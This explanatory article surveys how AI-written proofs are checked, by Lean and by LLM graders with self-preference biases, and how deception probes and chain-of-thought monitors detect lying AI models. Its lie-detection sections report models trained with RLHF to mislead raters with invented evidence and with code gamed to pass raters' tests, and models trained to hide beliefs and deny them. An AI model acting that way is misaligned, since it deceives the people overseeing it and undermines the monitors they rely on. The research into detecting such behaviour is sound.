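OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills material to a committee of five experts before publication, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that in early November the committee was checking that the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal proof followed the prose version. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee would release the Lean proof first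 and the 1,147 pages later.

The committee found that the formal theorem was incomplete. Douglas and colleagues write in their statement of 25 November that it was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They do not describe the missing condition, but a theorem that required only the general axioms of quantum field theory, for example, would not single out Yang–Mills, because much simpler theories also satisfy them. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The announced result was therefore correct, but the Lean theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim did not establish it.

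In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider similarly checked the Exponential Time Hypothesis result. He found that the Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper gives. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it is enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean did not check the paper's own bound.

Szeider also calculated how large a problem has to be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. For the version with the paper's best bound, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so although the hypothesis is false, the algorithm will not speed up any real calculation. Readers could not have learned of this limitation from knowing that the proof passed Lean.

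Nobody has yet checked most machine-written proofs in this way. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena argues that AI-written Lean code is an important signal only after certain tests, which people have not systematically run on this release. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection that sets papers beside their Lean versions, carries a similar warning that although the kernel has checked the proofs, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers.

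A proof checker also cannot determine who deserves credit. A Lean file records which library theorems a proof uses, but not where the idea came from. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction depends on. The committee concluded that a short delay before publication is worthwhile, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. Because physicists had not agreed on such a policy, it then released all the material it still held and marked each item as unassessed.

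### Graders that read ordinary prose

More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers had no Lean code, and three of those have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. Only a verifier that reads prose can automatically check proofs without Lean code.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe ProofAutoGrader, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They tested it on 840 solutions that 14 language models wrote to 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader received a reference solution and marking guidelines with each problem. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

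These correlations are between the average scores of the 14 models, so they are weak evidence of how well the grader judges a single proof. Suppose its score for each solution is typically off by 2 points out of 7, in a random direction. Over 30 problems, the typical error in the average shrinks to 2/√30, or less than 0.4 points. A grader that gave every solution exactly one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. ProofAutoGrader can therefore rank models well while making serious mistakes on individual solutions. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route. They recommend using it alongside human graders.

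The researchers also had five models grade 1,000 solutions one at a time, without a reference or guidelines, by sorting them into four categories from correct to incorrect. The categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The models scored between 44% and 54%. The version of Gemini that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad could solve most of the problems but put only half of the solutions in the right category.

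Automated graders agree much more closely with experts when they have a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 machine-written solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3 model differed from the experts by 1.68 points on average when it saw only the problem and the solution, and by 0.96 when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The researchers' final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five such runs and differs by 0.93. It came within a point of the experts' score on 78% of solutions, while two experts grading the same solution came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

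Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from using the same marking scheme, and its accuracy fell when the researchers substituted another. This is a problem for new research, which has no reference solution or marking scheme.

### Does a grader favour its own model's work?

Ma and colleagues also compared graders built on three models. Each grader scored proofs written by all three models. The table gives the average error in points, with the average over-scoring (+) or under-scoring (−) in brackets.

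| Grader built on | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Each grader made its largest errors on proofs by its own model. Favouritism can't explain all of these errors, because although Gemini and R1 over-scored their own proofs, o3, on which ProofGrader is built, under-scored its own. All three graders also over-scored Gemini's proofs, so those proofs may just have been unusually convincing.

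One can allow for this by subtracting each grader's leniency and the overall tendency of the three graders to over- or under-score each model's proofs. Each grader still scores its own model's proofs slightly higher than expected, by about 0.2 points for o3 and R1 and 0.4 for Gemini. This could reflect a mild bias in all three, including o3, but with only three graders it could also be chance.

### Why polished proofs get too much credit

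Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions for which the scores from ProofGrader's runs differed greatly from the experts' scores. ProofGrader gave too much credit about as often as too little. Solutions it scored too high usually followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, but had a false central claim. It also tended to treat fatal errors as small gaps in justification. When it scored a solution too low, it had often penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof or deducted points twice for one flaw.

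A solution's structure could mislead a grader. The marking scheme for one of the problems gives 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four steps, so a solution with a tidy section for each step will match it almost line by line. If the last section reaches a false conclusion, the grader will notice only by working through the mathematics.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines what models write when they accept a flawed proof. Sometimes the model repeats the flawed reasoning and declares it valid. In other cases, it invents an argument for a missing step and credits the proof's author with it. A strong mathematician can make the second mistake too, by filling a gap so easily that they don't notice it.

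One of the researchers' prompts exploits this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Between them, 12 prompts led a small open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. These counts rely on another model's description of each error, and the researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions by hand.

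Strict prompts also reject many correct proofs. When Naik and colleagues asked six models to judge proofs as simply correct or incorrect, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A prompt that demanded step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model rejected sound proofs. The best compromise for the smaller models was to ask 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accept a proof if at least eight answers were favourable. This raised their accuracy by up to 9.1%.

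For a more controlled test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. This produced 48 solutions. Two experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

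Ospanov and colleagues then built a grader that argues for every possible score. A model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and repeatedly rates how fair one of these grades is. At round t, it looks at the grade with the highest value of

average rating so far + c√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has already judged that grade and c is a constant. The first term sends it back to promising grades, and the second makes it reconsider grades it has looked at only a few times. This method, MABGrader, had 26.4% better agreement with the experts than ProofGrader and 14% less error. But one model plays both roles, so a flaw that it cannot recognise may escape it in both.

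### Between prose and formal proof

*Pseudo-formalisation* structures a proof as Lean does but keeps it in ordinary mathematical language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a series of short blocks. Each block states its premises, conclusion and argument, and names the earlier results it uses. No block may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular reasoning. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the earlier results are correct, and decides which of its objections are serious.

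In one Olympiad solution, the author showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite −d, but later assumed this meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. This does not follow, because the set {1, −2} contains no pair of opposites but has both signs. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, and a reader who half-remembers the first will accept the second. When the proof was rewritten so that the exact earlier result appeared next to the step that used it, the model caught the error.

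Barkallah and colleagues took their hardest test from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no leading model could solve at the time. Two or three mathematicians refereed each attempted proof in the project's second batch. The researchers dropped the attempts of one especially error-prone system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed, with 24 errors in all. Requiring agreement excluded the proofs that experts found hard to judge.

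| Method (GPT-5.5, one run) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Checking it block by block | 66% | 77% |

The two methods' recall differed by about three of the 24 errors, which is weak evidence on its own. Running the check several times and combining the alarms raised recall to 71% for the block method but barely changed it for the other, which seems to have missed the same errors each time. An alarm counted as a catch only if it explained what was wrong as well as where. Even the better method missed more than a quarter of the errors that referees had found.

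Both methods also began by checking that the proof addressed the problem posed. A proof can establish the wrong theorem whether it is written in prose or in Lean.

Barkallah and colleagues found the same advantage on a larger set of 100 research papers whose authors had posted corrections after publishing them online. The authors presumably believed their proofs when they first posted them. In one correction, the authors wrote that the proof of a lemma is wrong and that they no longer know whether their main result is true. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors after eight runs. They also flagged several other possible errors per paper. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors had missed or not mentioned, so the true precision is unknown.

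The researchers chose prose partly because formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and translating a research paper into Lean can take experts months or years. The releases of late 2026 have made this less of an obstacle, at least for companies with strong models. A Lean proof, when available, is much better evidence that a theorem is true.

If a model quietly repairs a gap while rewriting a prose proof into blocks, the checker will approve an argument the author never gave. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model compare the two versions and correct any differences. A model that translates a proof into Lean may also repair it. The theorem is still true, but a student or journal editor who wanted to know whether the original argument worked would have to compare the two proofs.

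## How lie detectors for AI systems work and what they catch

A grader that finds a false step in a proof cannot tell whether it is an honest error or deception by the model that wrote it. Lie detectors for AI systems try to distinguish the two. An output is deceptive if the system represents it internally as false or misleading, and an honest error if it is false but the system represents it as true. For example, if a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia but answers "Canberra" whenever it has no reason to lie, the Sydney answer is probably deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that older tests of honesty often treated a model's lack of knowledge as deception.

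Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Others are monitors, language models that read what another model writes or does.

### How well people spot lies

People are poor at spotting lies, even when they can watch the liar. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies, but also mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. In the standard model of such judgments, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56.

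Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested whether people are poor at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). But most behaviours researchers have studied have little or no connection with lying, so teaching people what to look for would probably help only a little.

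Bond and DePaulo later found that judgments depend more on the liar than on the judge. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, participants believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful people who didn't seem credible. A chatbot's fluent, confident answer may have a similar advantage, even though the reader has no face or voice to judge.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program.

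For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward learned from people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward learned from general preferences about chatbot responses. They had too few ratings of programs to learn a reward for code, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that human raters also relied on a few simple tests.

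Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes per program. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The false-negative rate here is the share of wrong answers that the raters accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false-positive rate.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | False-negative rate before | False-negative rate after |
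|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58% for the version before training.

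The raters would presumably have caught more errors with more time, and the programming result comes from a reward that only imitated human judgment. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards seem to have caused the misleading answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the models lied, because a model may learn to argue well for whichever answer it picks without representing that answer as false. A perfect lie detector would not flag such an answer, even though it misleads people.

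### How a probe works

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research developed the best-known deception probe and described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it and explained the procedure in *Did you lie?* (2026).

The researchers start by collecting examples of honesty and deception. They give a model factual statements, each after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They cut off the end of each statement so that the remaining words could lead to either a true or a false ending.

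They then record the model's activations at one layer of the network. For each token, this gives a list of several thousand numbers, the vector h. A standard method called logistic regression finds a weight for each number, which together form the vector w, and an offset b. The probe estimates the chance of deception as

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that these estimates match the labels as closely as possible.

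Suppose h had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. The score w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the estimated chance of deception 82%. For a whole answer, the researchers average the scores of its tokens.

The researchers set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary conversations from a collection called Alpaca and picking the score that only 1% of the answers exceed. This requires no examples of lies and fixes the false-positive rate at 1% for everyday requests, but the rate may be quite different for other kinds of conversation.

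### How many lies probes catch

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in role-play scenarios at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also used a test in which a model acts as a trading bot, trades on inside information, and then has to explain the trade to its boss.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the conversations, instead of first averaging the scores within each conversation. With the threshold set as the paper describes, recall fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary conversations. Short replies may explain the difference, because a five-token reply with a high score counts as a whole conversation under averaging but adds only five tokens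 to the pool under the code's method.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then ran a much broader test. They gave 31 open models trivia questions along with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

They also trained models to keep secrets. For each secret, they wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected answers the model gave with this prompt, and then trained the model on those answers with the prompt removed. One model learned to assume that its user was a woman. It chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, an open model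 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A "Did-You-Lie" probe, tested alongside the Apollo probe, reads the model's activations while it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. Another detector puts 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model after a possible lie and measures how strongly the model leans towards yes on each. A classifier then looks for a pattern in the 50 numbers. This method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

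The table gives median results. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. The Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, but a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations was nearly useless. The probe also performed at chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, so training was not the only cause. But the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the secret into the model did make it harder to detect.

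Across the 31 models, every detector tended to do better on the more capable ones, but this result covers only prompted lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools, shows how much a probe's detection rate can depend on its threshold. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of Gemini agents at work. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

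That probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records, rather than Gemini's own activations. The signal must therefore have been in the records, where a monitor might also have found it. This method is useful for checking agents whose activations are not available, but the result does not show that a probe can find a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

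### Probes that detect disobedience instead of lying

A probe can rely on shortcuts, just as a speech detector can rely on silence. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They paired each character's false answer with a true answer from the same model acting as an ordinary assistant.

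In the simplest test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well by detecting that the model was playing a character, without representing truth. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

In another test, giving the correct answer conflicted with following instructions. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

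| Probe's training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

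The first four probes seem to have partly learned to detect disobedience. The training data may explain this for the probe built on instructions. The statements in that data were true, so stating one after an instruction to be dishonest meant disobeying, and those examples were labeled "deceptive".

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on extra examples in which the model had orders to give the wrong answer. A false answer was then the obedient one, so obedience no longer predicted truth. A perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising after such training. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the probe had not trained on the characters.

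Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers tested only single replies from models with at most 70 billion parameters.

Their labels count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the user asked for a character who believes it. They chose this definition because a false claim can harm a reader whatever the reason for it. But a probe that follows the definition well would presumably flag a lot of harmless fiction.

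### Reading answers and written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor may read this reasoning, the system's actions, or both. Developers can use such a monitor without access to the model's activations, and it can point to the sentence that caused an alarm.

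Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as their monitor. They gave it each transcript without the prompt that encouraged honesty or lying and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 10, that the model had lied. A grade of 8 or more counted as an alarm. These are the balanced accuracies for prompted lies:

| Model under test | Written reasoning | Monitor | Apollo probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.84 |
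| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The monitor did better than the probe when it could read a model's reasoning, but little better than guessing when it had only the answers. GPT-5.5 Pro could probably identify many of the wrong trivia answers, but a wrong answer looks the same whether it comes from a lie or a mistake. The strict cut-off of 8 may also have excluded weaker signs of lying. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that probes can help when there is no reasoning to read.

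The monitor also did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only answers where the model's reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief, which gave the monitor an advantage because it reads that reasoning. They also had not told the models in the trivia test to hide their lies from the monitor.

A model's reasoning is useful evidence only as long as it shows what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring this reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each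 with its own indicator, so that developers can see where monitoring first fails. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may be too weak to do.

### What counts as a lie

Nearly all these results depend on lies that researchers requested or staged. In one setting of Liars' Bench, a widely used collection, researchers tell the model to deceive and then ask it whether a statement is true. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), an answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judges correctly without that instruction.

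*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such labels may not match the kind of deception that matters most, strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator, but by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

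Role-play is another source of doubt. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that takes the scene for fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience.

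A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, with the secret service prompt and others like it, a single message telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If the prompt had changed Gemini's representation of its own identity, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, although a simple labelling rule would count it as a lie.

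Some labels may also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. Liars' Bench includes multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, where a wrong answer counts as a lie told to prevent harm. If the key is wrong, a model could answer correctly and still be labelled as lying. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. The results conflicted with the key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

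The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that probes can do much worse on spontaneous cases than on staged ones. They tested a type of probe built from a model's activations as it answers yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?". This type of probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a trigger phrase, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that misled raters. Perhaps it failed to detect deception that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, or perhaps the models did not represent their programs as wrong, so there was no lie to detect. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent way to establish what the models represented.

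One response is to detect known falsehoods and set aside the question of intent, as Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues, and von Klinski and colleagues all do in some form. Falsehoods are easier to produce and label than strategic deception. But researchers still need to know what the model represents as true, and a detector of false statements could miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen facts.

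A model's written reasoning can sometimes settle whether it lied. If a model writes that it will hide a fact and then does so, few people would dispute that it lied. But researchers who rely only on this evidence will label a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so they can't find out whether a detector catches such lies.

Cooney and colleagues also checked whether their models' hidden beliefs showed up in new situations. Two models that had learned their user's gender assumed it in 60% and 78% of tasks where it was relevant, such as translation. Models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. These results make it less likely that the models were only repeating trained responses. The researchers acknowledge that some circularity remains. They need some way to find out what a model believes before they can label a lie, so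 they can test detectors only on models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting.

Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, its log is evidence that it lied. But the agent may have lost track of what it did, so even this evidence needs careful interpretation.

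Finally, detectors that learn from staged lies might also work on spontaneous ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but argue that nobody can yet test it properly. Detectors did poorly on lies that models were trained to tell, even though those models had not been trained to evade detection, which gives some reason for pessimism.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "there is a 95% chance that this model has no hidden goal". Even on prompted lies told by GLM-5.1, one of the more capable models they tested, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several tools in an investigation, where a detector would be useful even if it responded to misbehaviour in general and not specifically to lies.

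## When to believe an alarm that no person can confirm by looking

A detector can be right about most of the items it checks and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 speech recordings, of which 100 are fake, and its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are true, a precision of 16%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 genuine recordings, and about 91% of its alarms would be true.

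For a base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

odds that an alarm is true = b/(1 − b) × r/f.

The first factor is the odds that a recording is fake before the alarm, here 1 to 99. The second is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a fake than a genuine recording, which is 19 for the first detector and 950 for the second. Raising the first detector's recall to 100% would increase its precision only from 16% to 17%, so when fakes are rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. If only one recording in a thousand were fake, about half of the second detector's alarms would be false.

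Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. In Epoch AI's test, two detectors flagged none of 495 human-written passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human writing would get the same result about one time in twenty. If 1% of essays were machine-written and that detector caught them all, 37% of its alarms would still be false.

Asking a person to listen to the flagged recording adds little. In the 2026 listening game, people labeled 71% of the fakes as fake, but also 36% of the genuine clips. A listener who agrees with an alarm therefore roughly doubles the odds that it is true. For the first detector, that would raise the chance of a true alarm from 16% to about 28%. If the listener disagrees, the chance falls to about 8%. Both figures assume that the listener and the detector make their mistakes independently.

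### Ways to make an alarm checkable

An alarm is easier to believe if it comes with something a person can check. The table starts with the kinds of evidence that require the least trust in the verifier.

| What supports the alarm | How to check it | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An input that makes a program fail, or a counterexample to a theorem | Run it or work it through | Nothing about the verifier |
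| A pointer to the exact faulty line | Read the line | One's own ability to judge it |
| A record of origin | Compare it with the output | Whoever kept the record |
| A later outcome | Wait | The verifier, until the outcome is known |
| Agreement from a different kind of verifier | Compare the two results | Both verifiers, and that they make different mistakes |
| A score alone | No direct check | The verifier entirely |

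A counterexample appears in *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors in published AI papers. One paper had a theorem about a neural network that reads graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. According to the theorem, the network always gives different graphs different representations, as long as each of its component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. GPT-5 flagged a step in the proof that assumed that if two graphs produce the same collection of values, the values must also match node by node.

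This alarm showed only a gap in the proof, so the theorem could still have been true. A human reviewer then found two graphs that disprove it. One has two unconnected nodes with the values 0 and 2, and the other has two with the values 1 and 3. The network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The network then pools the values from before and after the layer, which gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs. A reader can confirm this in a minute or two without trusting the checker or the reviewer.

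Pointing to a line works well when the reader can judge that line. Another paper gave 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in a table. Anyone can see that these conflict, though only the authors know which is right. A third paper divided one probability distribution by another where the ratio does not exist, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. A reader who knows the relevant mathematics can check that alarm, but for anyone else it is little better than a score.

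Records of origin can also settle whether an AI agent invented a number. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and recorded which output file each of some 1.92 million numbers came from. If a verifier suspects that an agent invented a number, somebody can open the file and check. But the file settles the matter only if the agent could not have altered it.

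People can check an alarm against later outcomes without trusting the verifier, but acting on the alarm can prevent those outcomes. A bank that blocks every flagged transfer may never learn which ones would have led to a fraud complaint. To measure its detector's precision, it would have to investigate a random sample of the flagged transfers.

A second verifier's agreement can be strong evidence if the two make independent mistakes. With two such detectors, each with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged recording is fake would rise from 16% when one flags it to 78% when both do. If they always flag the same genuine recordings, the second adds nothing. Independence is hard to get from two copies of a language model. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an account of a protein-design competition in which one team gave an agent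 the separate role of reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the agents whose work it checked.

### Why an explanation is weaker than a demonstration

Language models usually explain their alarms, but a good explanation is less conclusive than a valid counterexample, though it can feel just as conclusive. By the odds formula, an explanation supports an alarm only to the extent that true alarms come with convincing explanations more often than false ones do. A fluent model can write a convincing explanation for almost any alarm, so the ratio of those two rates may be close to 1. A valid counterexample proves a theorem false, because a true theorem has none.

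One of the false alarms that Bianchi and colleagues found involved a paper that used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it precisely. The checker reported that Z was not a probability vector, probably because most papers use z for something else. A reader who knew the usual notation might have found this convincing and not looked up the definition.

An explanation is still useful if it tells the reader where to look. Some of the checker's other false alarms came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one case, the conversion had dropped a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong. The researchers found these conversion errors relatively easy to identify from the checker's reasoning.

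### How many errors AI checkers find in published papers

Bianchi and colleagues' checker uses one run of GPT-5 to look for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text. A second run rechecks each one and discards those it judges false. The researchers tested the checker on 60 papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious error. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 alarms and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They had built the checker, so independent reviewers might have confirmed fewer.

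The 83.2% precision figure doesn't measure recall, because the researchers only examined what the checker had flagged. At the same precision, the checker would have found 88% of the errors if the 60 papers contained 300 in all, but only 10% if they contained 2,630.

To estimate recall, the researchers took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and inserted six errors into every copy. The checker found an average of 60% of the 90 errors over three runs. It did best on mathematics, at 66.7%, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8%.

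Across 2,500 papers from leading AI venues, the checker raised an average of 4.66 alarms per paper. If 83.2% of those were true and the checker found 60% of all errors, the average paper would contain about 6.5 errors. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers were not typical and seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the confirmed errors were minor. The checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag on a paper means very little. Readers need to know which error it flagged and how much of the paper depends on it.

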